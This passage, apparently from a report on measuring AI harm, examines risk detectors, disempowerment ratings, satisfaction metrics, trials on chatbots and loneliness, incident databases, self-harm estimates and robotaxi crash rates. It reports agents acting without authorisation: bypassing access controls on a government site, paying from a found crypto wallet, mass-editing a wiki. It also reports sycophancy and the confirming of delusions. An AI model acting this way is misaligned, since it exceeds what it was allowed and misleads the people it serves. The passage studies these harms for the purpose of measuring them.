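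Labelled examples are scarce, so Akpinar and colleagues generated their own. One language model wrote prompts meant to provoke each behaviour, and others replied. A judge model then labelled the 47,062 replies for all eight behaviours. One human annotator labelled a selected subset and agreed with its labels 92.4% of the time.

The best detector works in two stages. A lightweight classifier picks out suspicious replies, and a language model evaluates only those. On replies set aside for testing, its precision averaged 0.86 over the eight behaviours and its recall averaged 0.76, so it missed about a quarter of the cases. All the detectors did worst on claims of emotion, where they must distinguish "I miss you" from "I'm happy to help". Because there was only one annotator, these scores measure how well the detector matches one person's reading of the definitions. A second annotator could have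 shown how much that reading varies between people.

The study does not estimate how common the behaviours are in everyday use. Its own replies came from prompts designed to provoke the behaviours, and in real conversations the annotator checked only replies that a detector had flagged. In about 10,000 replies from WildChat, the share flagged for at least one behaviour ranged from 0.4% to 3.8%, depending on the detector. One of these figures looks wrong, because the two-stage detector flagged 1.5% of replies and the language-model judge alone flagged 0.4%, yet the two-stage detector should flag only replies that the judge also flags.

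The more useful result is that flagged replies tend to cluster. Akpinar and colleagues ran the detector on 705 conversations from DelusionEval, a collection of real chats with signs of delusional thinking. When a reply contained attachment reinforcement, the next one did so about seven times as often as the average reply. For claims of emotion, the factor was 3.6. A developer could therefore learn more from runs of flagged replies than from isolated ones. The clustering doesn't show that the behaviour escalates, and some of it may simply reflect differences between conversations, since a romantic role-play will contain many such replies and a chat about tax very few.

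### Rating whole conversations

The rates for Claude given earlier come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which assesses each conversation as a whole. The paper calls a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers rated each conversation's *potential* to have these effects, from none to severe.

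| Potential for | Mild | Severe | Severe cases | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude leaves a minor error uncorrected | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% of conversations |
| Distorted value judgements | The user sometimes asks what Claude thinks is right | The user hands moral judgement over to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
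| Distorted actions | The user asks for advice on minor decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% of conversations |

The data were 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest.

More than 95% of the grader's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a weak test on a four-level scale, because a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". If the grader wrongly marked 1 conversation in 10,000 as severe for distorted actions, those mistakes would make up more than half of the reported rate of 1 in 6,000.

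The potential for harm was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions. The rate was less than 1% for conversations about software, which made up around 40% of the traffic. If many more programmers began using the system, the overall rate would therefore fall without anyone being better off. A developer that tracks the metric should report it separately for each subject.

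The last column of the table comes closest to measuring harm. It counts conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief, or to have acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". These signs appeared in about 10% of the conversations with at least moderate potential for distorted beliefs, and in about 2% of those with at least moderate potential for distorted actions. Sharma and colleagues think these figures probably understate the problem, because people who regret a message have little reason to return and tell the chatbot. They also examined each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed a dependence that grew over many short chats.

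### Why satisfaction is a poor KPI for these harms

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The share of thumbs up would be an obvious KPI, since it is easy to collect, arrives daily and comes from the people the product is meant to help. Sharma and colleagues compared this share with their own ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations.

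Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average where users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own, partly because the researchers looked for expressions of regret when identifying these cases. It stayed above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, perhaps because someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy may be grateful to the chatbot that confirmed it.

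People who click these buttons are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. Experiments avoid both problems. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Some used a sycophantic version, which tended to affirm what they had done, and others used a version that did not. Those who used the sycophantic version gave 25% higher ratings of how right they had been and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The study measured what people intended to do, so it does not show how many failed to apologize as a result. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers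 three experiments with 2,405 people in total and reaches the same conclusion.

Users' satisfaction ratings also depend on when a developer collects them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had about 2,000 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, participants rated versions that acted like a friend 11 points more engaging than businesslike ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A developer that chose between the versions after one session would overestimate how much people like the friendly one in the long run.

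These findings are a strong reason not to reward a team or train a model for user satisfaction alone. This problem may already affect training. Sharma and colleagues tested a *preference model*, a program that scores replies during training to imitate human preferences, on 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over the user's judgement. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not make this behaviour much more or less common. The thumbs data gave reason to fear a worse result, but the preference model still gave little protection.

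Satisfaction ratings still show whether people found an answer clear or useful. A developer could keep them as a KPI and also require that a release does not raise the rate of risky conversations. Surveying users again a few weeks later would catch some actions they regret but not false beliefs they still hold, so someone else has to check the facts.

### Harm compared with what

To say that a chatbot caused harm is to compare two situations, only one of which ever occurs:

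harm caused = outcome with the chatbot − outcome for the same people without it

The invented figures below show how far a simple comparison of users and non-users can be from this quantity.

| Group of 10,000 people | Lonely |
|---|---|
| People who do not use the chatbot | 1,500 |
| Heavy users | 3,000 |
| The same heavy users, if the chatbot did not exist | 2,800 |

Heavy users are twice as likely to be lonely as non-users, but the chatbot accounts for only 200 of the 1,500 extra cases. The other 1,300 are due to *selection*, meaning that lonely people were more likely to start using the chatbot.

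The 200 is a net figure. The chatbot might have made 500 people lonely who would otherwise have been fine, and relieved 300 who would otherwise have been lonely. The calculation should include the harm averted. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer worked better than texting with a chatbot. So the same chatbot may help someone who would otherwise watch YouTube alone and hurt someone who would otherwise call a friend.

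A developer can estimate the missing row of the table in several ways. SCAI's *Methodologies For AI Safety Evaluation*, a discussion paper from the Singapore Conference on AI, recommends establishing a baseline before a system is deployed and then checking whether harm has increased. This is good advice for a new product in one school or hospital, but the big chatbots are already deployed. Even with a baseline, a before-and-after comparison would mix the chatbot's effect with everything else that changed in those years.

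Following the same people over time helps separate the effects of chatbot use from differences in who chooses to use chatbots. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds* describes a survey that examined whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or the reverse. It surveyed 2,149 adults in four countries in four waves over 12 months, though fewer than half completed all four. Such surveys can establish whether loneliness or chatbot use came first, but they cannot rule out that something else, such as a divorce, caused both.

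Random assignment addresses selection. If a coin toss decides who uses the chatbot, the two groups should be equally lonely at the start, apart from chance. But even a perfect trial of the hypothetical chatbot would show only a net 200 people harmed, not that it harmed 500 and helped 300.

### What the trials found

Four trials from 2025 and 2026 followed people for two to four weeks. The MIT and OpenAI study *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text or by one of two kinds of voice, and to talk about personal, impersonal or freely chosen subjects. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared more and less sycophantic chatbots. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao,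 Wang and colleagues, 2026) paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. Kirk and colleagues varied how hard the chatbot tried to form a relationship.

| Trial | Comparison | Length | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice; type of subject | 4 weeks | No significant differences between the assigned groups |
| Kirk and colleagues | Friendly or businesslike chatbot | 4 weeks | More attachment to the friendly one; no difference in emotional or social health |
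| Ibrahim and colleagues | More or less sycophantic chatbot | 3 weeks | Sycophancy made people less satisfied with their real-world social interactions |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or 1 day without AI | 2 weeks | Less loneliness and more contact in person after 14 days; no difference in emotional state |

Fang and colleagues also found that people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever group they were in. This is easy to mistake for a result of the experiment, but nobody assigned the amount of use, so selection could explain it. The trial was also too small to detect modest effects. With about 327 people for each of the text and voice versions, a comparison of two versions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least:

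2.8 × √(2/327) ≈ 0.22 standard deviations

Adjusting for people's starting scores would improve on this somewhat. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, as *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out, so it could not have detected a harm that text and voice cause equally.

Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and installed a browser extension that blocked AI assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more among those who stopped using the assistants for 14 days than among those who stopped for one. On a bell curve, that would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.19. Two weeks after the trial, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations.

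This result is important because most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues. When somebody asks a chatbot for a recipe instead of phoning their mother, the log contains a good conversation, and even a completely accurate grader could not find the harm in it.

The trial has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. Those who gave up AI for two weeks could earn a bonus of $80, while the others could earn less than $6. About 14% of the two-week group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 26% of the other group. This could bias the comparison if lonelier people were more or less likely to leave, though a correction for dropout gave similar results. Everyone had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who depend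 on it heavily were probably underrepresented.

Kirk and colleagues' finding of no effect on health is compatible with this because they compared two kinds of chatbot, while Zhao and colleagues compared using AI with not using it. A developer that only tests versions of its product against each other will miss any harm the versions share.

### Do the risk factors predict harm?

Akpinar and colleagues chose eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm, but they say that linking these behaviours to what happens to users still requires long-term studies. A developer could therefore reduce all eight and find that its users were no better off. Rismani and colleagues found the same problem with predictive validity across the research literature.

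Kirk and colleagues' trial is the best available evidence on the question, because it randomised behaviours that overlap with Akpinar and colleagues' list. Kirk and colleagues altered the internal workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions talked about having feelings and experiences, and expressed more interest in the relationship with the user.

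The warm versions increased attachment. Sadness at the end of a conversation was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than with the cold versions. For every 23 people who used a warm version rather than a cold one, about one more developed a pattern that the researchers associate with dependency, in which they liked the chatbot less over time but grew sadder to part from it. Yet emotional health did not differ, and the confidence interval excludes an average difference of more than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. This is much stronger evidence of no effect than Fang and colleagues' result, but it covers only short daily conversations over one month.

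Attachment was highest with the moderately warm version and lower with the warmest, which people liked less. If that holds for other chatbots, a developer could tone down an off-puttingly warm chatbot, halve the number of flagged replies, and increase attachment. A simple count of risk factors would then fall even though the attachment it is supposed to warn of had grown.

Severe harm to a few people barely changes an average effect. If a chatbot worsened the health of 1 user in 1,000 by two standard deviations, the average would change by 0.002 standard deviations, which none of these trials could detect.

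To test whether the behaviours that the detectors flag predict harm, researchers could collect logs from volunteers, run the detectors on the chatbot's replies, and survey the volunteers every month for a year, using questions that do not depend on the logs. The behaviours would predict harm if people who received more flagged replies became lonelier than others who started out equally lonely and used the chatbot equally often. But the behaviours might not cause the harm, because users who are about to become lonelier may ask for more affection and receive it.

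To test causation, a developer could give each participant the ordinary product and decide by a separate coin toss whether to switch off each of the eight behaviours. Nobody would receive a riskier chatbot than the one already on sale. The developer could test all eight behaviours on the same group, since each would be switched off for about half the participants. The trial would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, and about 12,500 to have the same chance of detecting an effect half that size.

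If switching off a behaviour did not change loneliness or dependence, the developer should stop treating that behaviour as an indicator of those harms. The trial would have to be much larger for rarer outcomes. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 has a mental-health crisis in a given period and a behaviour doubles that risk. Detecting the difference would take about 23,500 people in each group, which is a small experiment for a company with hundreds of millions of users but too large for most universities.

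## Incident counts and the amount of use behind them

Some harms too rare for a trial to detect still appear in newspapers, lawsuits or regulators' files, and incident databases collect these cases. The best known are the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit archive, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both depend mainly on news reports.

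### What the databases record

The AI Incident Database accepts any alleged harm or near-harm in which an AI system may have played a part. Volunteers submit articles, and human editors group them into incidents. The OECD uses language models to sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated stories. The OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) is a hazard entry because the company had only warned about what its models might make possible. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) concerns harm that developers said they had already suffered.

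Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. Part of the gap comes from how they count. The OECD's software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a story that resurfaces a week later can be counted as a second incident. In the AI Incident Database, by contrast, a single entry may cover several instances of harm, as Hoffmann (2025) points out in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*.

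Most harms probably reach neither database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved and keep a record of it. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, and the database has to pick up the report and judge it relevant. If half the remaining cases passed each of these six steps, only 1 in 64 would appear. A shocking chatbot reply in English is much more likely to appear than a credit model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. Hoffmann adds that some harms, such as the effect of AI companions on human relationships, rarely occur as separate incidents.

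### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

The number of entries depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose the dose chatbot becomes safer and more popular, and journalists take an interest in it.

| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose conversations | 5 million | 20 million | × 4 |
| Illnesses per 100,000 conversations | 5 | 2.5 | × 0.5 |
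| Illnesses | 250 | 500 | × 2 |
| Share that reach the database | 2% | 6% | × 3 |
| Database entries | 5 | 30 | × 6 |

Each conversation had become half as risky, but someone who saw only the last row might conclude that the chatbot had become six times as dangerous.

Hoffmann reports that the AI Incident Database had added 279 incidents since the start of 2025. Hoffmann attributes the surge to wider use of AI and thinks it suggests that current ways of preventing harm may be falling short. That is a fair concern about the total amount of harm, but the count can't show that AI systems have become more dangerous to use. The count also depends on the reporting habits of a small group, since 123 named contributors sent in 84% of the database's submissions.

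### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues borrow their approach from epidemiology, where researchers also have to work with incomplete reports and populations of unknown size. They begin with a *monitoring question*, which has four parts:

- **Subject:** who or what is at risk, such as parents of young children.
- **Opportunity:** what exposes them to the harm, such as asking the chatbot for a dose.
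- **Risk event:** the harm to count, such as a child who falls ill from the wrong dose.
- **Timeframe:** the period, such as a calendar year.

The full question is how many of the parents who consult the chatbot about a dose in a given year have a child who falls ill as a result. The analyst has to choose the denominator before looking at any data.

Next, the analyst estimates harm and exposure in two periods, using the best evidence available. At tier 1, the analyst takes the number directly from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports. At tier 2, the analyst combines partial sources. At tier 3, experts suggest a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst moves to tier 4 and gives no estimate. The final result has the confidence level of the weaker of the two estimates. Incident databases usually supply only a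 lower limit on harm.

The analyst then calculates the change in harm per exposure:

(later harm ÷ earlier harm) ÷ (later exposure ÷ earlier exposure)

Any bias that stays the same in both periods cancels out of the trend. If 2% of the illnesses in the table had reached the database each year, the totals would have been too low by a factor of 50, but the trend would have been right. Because the share reaching the database tripled, dividing the entries by the number of conversations would make the rate appear to have risen by half.

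Two trends, one in exposure and one in harm per exposure, determine the class.

| Class | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Act urgently and look for causes |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Keep monitoring, since safeguards seem to work |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protect the people still exposed |
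| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue the current approach |
| Unclassifiable | At least one trend is too uncertain | | Collect better data |

The classes describe only the direction of change, so a small problem can be classed as escalating and a huge one as mitigating. Total harm can grow even in the mitigating class if exposure rises faster than the rate falls.

### Chatbots and self-harm

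The paper's main case is the number of conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them. An inadequate response therefore counts as a "harm" whether or not anyone was hurt.

No source gave the answer directly, so Mengesha and colleagues built a tier 2 estimate in four steps:

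1. **Users.** From ChatGPT's user numbers and its share of web traffic, they estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. **Exposure.** They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, the share OpenAI published in October 2025. That gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
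3. **Failure rate.** From OpenAI's test results, they took the share of inadequate responses to be 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.
4. **Harm.** Multiplying exposure by the failure rate gave 2.4 million inadequate responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The change in harm per exposure is then:

(4 ÷ 2.4) ÷ (12 ÷ 4) = 1.67 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.56

The paper gives this division as 3/1.7 instead of 1.7/3, but its conclusion is correct. Inadequate responses rose by about two-thirds while their rate fell by almost half, so the case belongs in the mitigating class.

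Mengesha and colleagues gave each harm estimate an uncertainty factor of 2 and each exposure estimate a factor of 1.5. A factor of 2 on an estimate of 4 million means the true number has a 95% chance of being between 2 and 8 million. The researchers then drew random values from these ranges many times and classified each draw. In the published result, 58.6% of draws were mitigating, 31.6% were unclassifiable and 9.8% were escalating.

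These percentages differ from the shares of draws in each class. With the paper's inputs, the rate falls by more than 5% in about 82% of draws and rises by more than 5% in about 14%. The method takes the difference, a little under 70%, as the classifiable part and divides it between mitigating and escalating in proportion to their draws. It counts the rest as unclassifiable. Under the model, the probability that the rate fell is therefore well above 58.6%.

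The incident databases alone would have given a more alarming picture. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12, and the number of harms they described rose from 2 to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025. Two entries caused nearly all of the increase in harms. One of them was based on OpenAI's own statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, so the company added thousands of apparent harms to the count by publishing an exposure figure. In the OECD monitor, matching entries rose from 8 to 77. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and stories about general patterns, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

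### How far the estimate can be trusted

The failure rates come from OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations, and OpenAI says error rates on such prompts do not represent average traffic. If chatbots failed a tenth as often in ordinary conversations about suicide, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000 instead of 2.4 million and 4 million. The actual ratio between the two failure rates is unknown, so the totals are not a reliable estimate of how many people received a bad response.

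Despite this problem, the trend would still hold if the tests exaggerated failures to the same degree in both years. There is some evidence that they did, since OpenAI's October 2025 update cut failures on suicide and self-harm by 61% on the test set and by an estimated 65% in real traffic. But the larger drop in the estimate came in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and there is no comparable traffic figure for that change. The inputs to the estimate imply that the October model failed 87% less often than GPT-4o, but clinicians who compared the two models found only 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses.

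A deeper problem is that the exposure estimate has almost no effect on the finding about the rate. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the failure rate, so dividing harm by exposure returns the failure rate. The 0.56 is the average test failure rate in 2025, about 33%, divided by the 60% assumed for 2024. If the number of conversations were wrong by a factor of ten in both years, the result would be the same. The finding is about OpenAI's tests, whose results Mengesha and colleagues apply to every chatbot in the country.

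Harm per exposure would have fallen to roughly 0.7 of its earlier value if failures had only halved from August 2025 onwards, or if ChatGPT alone had improved and its competitors had stayed at 60%. If both were true, it would have fallen to about 0.8. The case stays in the mitigating class each time, so the direction of the change looks fairly robust, but the improvement could be much smaller than the paper suggests.

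Annual totals also don't show changes within 2025. The paper's inputs imply roughly 600,000 inadequate responses in July and 130,000 in December, even though the number of users kept growing. A regulator who read only that harm had risen by two-thirds would have missed this decline.

### Attacks and scams

Mengesha and colleagues declined to give an estimate for AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms. They relied mainly on annual data breach reports from the telecom company Verizon. In those reports, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The size of most victims was unknown, so the apparent fall at large firms may be noise. No source recorded which breaches involved AI.

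Exposure was even harder to measure, because the right denominator is the number of attempted attacks, including those that failed or went unnoticed. Almost every incident that large firms reported was a successful breach, probably because they deal with failed attacks internally. An analyst who divided breaches by reported incidents would wrongly conclude that attackers nearly always succeed.

The trend in harm was at least visible for investment scams that use deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or voices). Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but the FBI's report had no section on AI until 2025, when about 4,400 of the complaints mentioned it. Older surveys suggest that only about 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a consumer organisation. The AI Incident Database was little help because its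 matching entries for 2025 described anywhere from 23 to 970,166 harms.

Security companies have reported large increases in deepfake use, such as a fourfold rise in deepfakes detected worldwide between 2023 and 2024. None of these figures measures how many scam attempts reached Americans. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that attempts are growing faster than losses, which would make this case mitigating too, but did not think the evidence was good enough to say so.

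Accidents are easier to study than attacks because people are exposed to them through ordinary use, which companies tend to record. Attackers decide how often people are exposed to an attack, and they don't publish records of what they do.

### Robotaxis

Crash counts for driverless taxis come much closer to having a proper denominator. US companies must report their crashes, one large operator publishes its mileage, and police records show how often human drivers crash in the same cities.

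An incident count must be divided by the amount of use that produced those incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database by miles driven in California and gets 1.67 per million miles, compared with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers nationally. It warns against relying on this comparison because the incidents come from several jurisdictions and include near-misses and software faults that no human driver would report.

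Mengesha and colleagues used federal crash reports instead. The reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 reports per million miles. They gave the mitigating class a weight of 91%. But *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the US road-safety institute IIHS, notes that the reporting rules changed in 2025. Until then, companies had to log minor incidents such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Some of the fall may therefore come from the new rules, and comparing two periods can't remove a bias that changes between them.

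To account for the difference in reporting, the IIHS researchers read each crash report from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million miles. That was 68% below the human rate, which implies a human rate of about 4 per million. If the same 22% applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, counting every report would have given a rate of nearly 6 per million, almost 50% above the human rate.

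*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. The study is peer-reviewed, though Waymo's own staff conducted it. ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections* reports its most striking result, a 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections. Waymo has published newer figures on its website, through June 2026.

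| Study | Driverless miles | Outcome | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* | 56.7 million | Injury crashes at intersections | 96% fewer |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Crashes a person would report to the police | 68% fewer |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Injury crashes | 81% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Injury crashes | 82% fewer |
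| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer |

The close agreement on injury crashes is reassuring, because IIHS is independent of Waymo.

### Disputes over the human benchmark

The size of the reduction depends on the human crash rate as much as on the cars' own. Waymo reports more injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco (0.67) than in Phoenix (0.56), but its reduction is larger in San Francisco (90% compared with 71%) because the human benchmark is 6.71 there and only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This is reasonable because some streets are more dangerous than others, but it makes the result depend on a model of where people crash.

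IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, though it counted all police-reportable crashes, not just those with injuries. Streetsblog NYC (2026) suggests that the low figure may reflect inconsistent decisions about which crashes are police-reportable.

Waymo also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, and raises the human benchmark to account for them. Without this adjustment, the overall benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to it would shrink from 82% to 74%. The 32% figure is a national estimate, so it may be wrong for particular cities, but no plausible value would make Waymo's crash rate higher than the benchmark.

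People also disagree about which drivers to compare robotaxis with. The average includes people who are drunk or half asleep, and Streetsblog NYC regards "safer than humans" as too low a bar. A stricter comparison is with people driving the newest cars, which have modern safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study that made both comparisons using insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people in the newest cars. The stricter comparison made little difference, but that group can still include drunk drivers.

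The number of miles driven limits what can be concluded about the most serious crashes. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it has had none in either city. In Los Angeles it has driven 67 million miles without one, so by the rule of three the upper limit on its crash rate is about 0.045 per million miles, well below the human benchmark of 0.15. In Atlanta it has driven only 8.6 million miles, so the upper limit is about 0.35, which is above the benchmark of 0.22. The Atlanta data are therefore compatible with Waymo's cars being no safer than human drivers.

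All of these rates are for Waymo because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, but it could not determine which company's cars crashed more often per mile. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage data. This can show that one type makes up an unusually large share of robotaxi crashes, but not whether robotaxis crash more often than human drivers.

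### OpenAI's list of agent incidents

Developers' published lists of AI incidents have the same gap as the figures for Cruise and Zoox. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases in which its models did something nobody had authorised. In one, an agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online.

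Forlini does not report how many runs, tasks or hours of use the 19 cases came from. If they came from 100,000 runs, about 1 run in 5,000 went wrong, compared with about 1 in 5 million if they came from 100 million runs.

The list isn't a complete count either. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had reached more websites than OpenAI had described in detail. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* later described how the agents took over a German wiki about coding and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". If a developer leaves out repeats, its list can show how many kinds of failure it has seen but not how often each one occurs. The count also depends on what is counted, since the events on the wiki could be one incident or 15,000 unauthorised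 edits.

Readers also cannot use such lists to rank companies. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's safety reports and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. The difference may mean that Anthropic's agents misbehaved more or that the company disclosed more. METR cannot rule out that companies kept much more severe incidents to themselves or failed to notice them.

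The dates are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced six cases on September 16. A month later the list had 19, most of which happened in May or June. The four cases OpenAI added in mid-October all happened in June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. A low count for recent months may therefore mean only that OpenAI has not found the cases yet.

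Future counts will be no easier to compare. OpenAI says it has blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which should prevent some incidents. It has also extended its monitoring to all trial-and-error training and evaluation runs, which should detect more of the rest. The count could therefore rise or fall next year whether or not the models behave better.

To turn the list into a rate, OpenAI would have to count every case that met a fixed definition, including repeats, and publish the number of runs it had monitored. It would also have to estimate the share of violations the monitor catches, for example by planting known violations among the runs and counting how many it flags. Training runs and customers' tasks would need separate rates, because an agent in training may have different permissions and safeguards from one that a customer uses.

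## Severity, and adding up different harms

The dose chatbot's wrong-dose rate counts an answer that causes a night of nausea the same as one that damages a child's liver. To compare the two, a developer has to multiply how often each harm occurs by how bad it is:

expected harm = sum over all types of harm of (exposure × probability of harm per use × severity)

Suppose that of every 100,000 conversations about medication doses, 100 are followed by a night of nausea and 0.5 by liver damage. Liver damage then accounts for more total harm only if a case of it is more than 200 times as severe as a night of nausea.

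| Severity of B, if A is 1 | Harm from A per 100,000 | Harm from B per 100,000 | B's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 91% |

Conversation logs can't be used to determine which row is right, but the choice can affect whether an update counts as an improvement. If an update cuts A failures from 100 to 80 and doubles B failures from 0.5 to 1, the total number of failures falls by 19%. But total harm rises if a B failure is more than 40 times as bad as an A failure.

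*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies the formula to deliberate misuse. For each route of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. It then adds up the results and subtracts the harm that attackers would do without AI. Each domain has its own unit of harm, so the method doesn't require comparing stolen money with deaths. A company must still make that comparison if it splits one safety budget between fraud and bioweapons.

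### Ordinal scales

The most common way to rate severity is an *ordinal scale*, which ranks harms without stating how far apart they are. The World Health Organization's scale has five levels: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians used it to label harmful treatment steps so that the researchers could see which levels language models were most likely to repeat.

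Examples attached to the levels, called anchors, help raters agree. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, Doshi (2026) scored six small models' answers to 200 real patient questions from 0 to 5. Advice to "stop your insulin" scores 5, and a suggestion to try a saline rinse scores 1. Three language models acted as judges. Their agreement, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, was about 0.7 for statements about doses, but only 0.19 and 0.31 for the two categories that require clinical judgement.

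An ordinal scale ranks levels without measuring the distance between them, so a 4 need not be twice as bad as a 2. For this reason, Doshi scores each answer by its worst feature instead of adding the features up. But the study then averages the scores across answers, which assumes equal distances, as adding does. The models' averages ranged from 1.24 to 1.43. An average of 1.25 over 200 answers could come from 150 answers that score 1 and 50 that score 2, or from 150 harmless answers and 50 that could kill someone.

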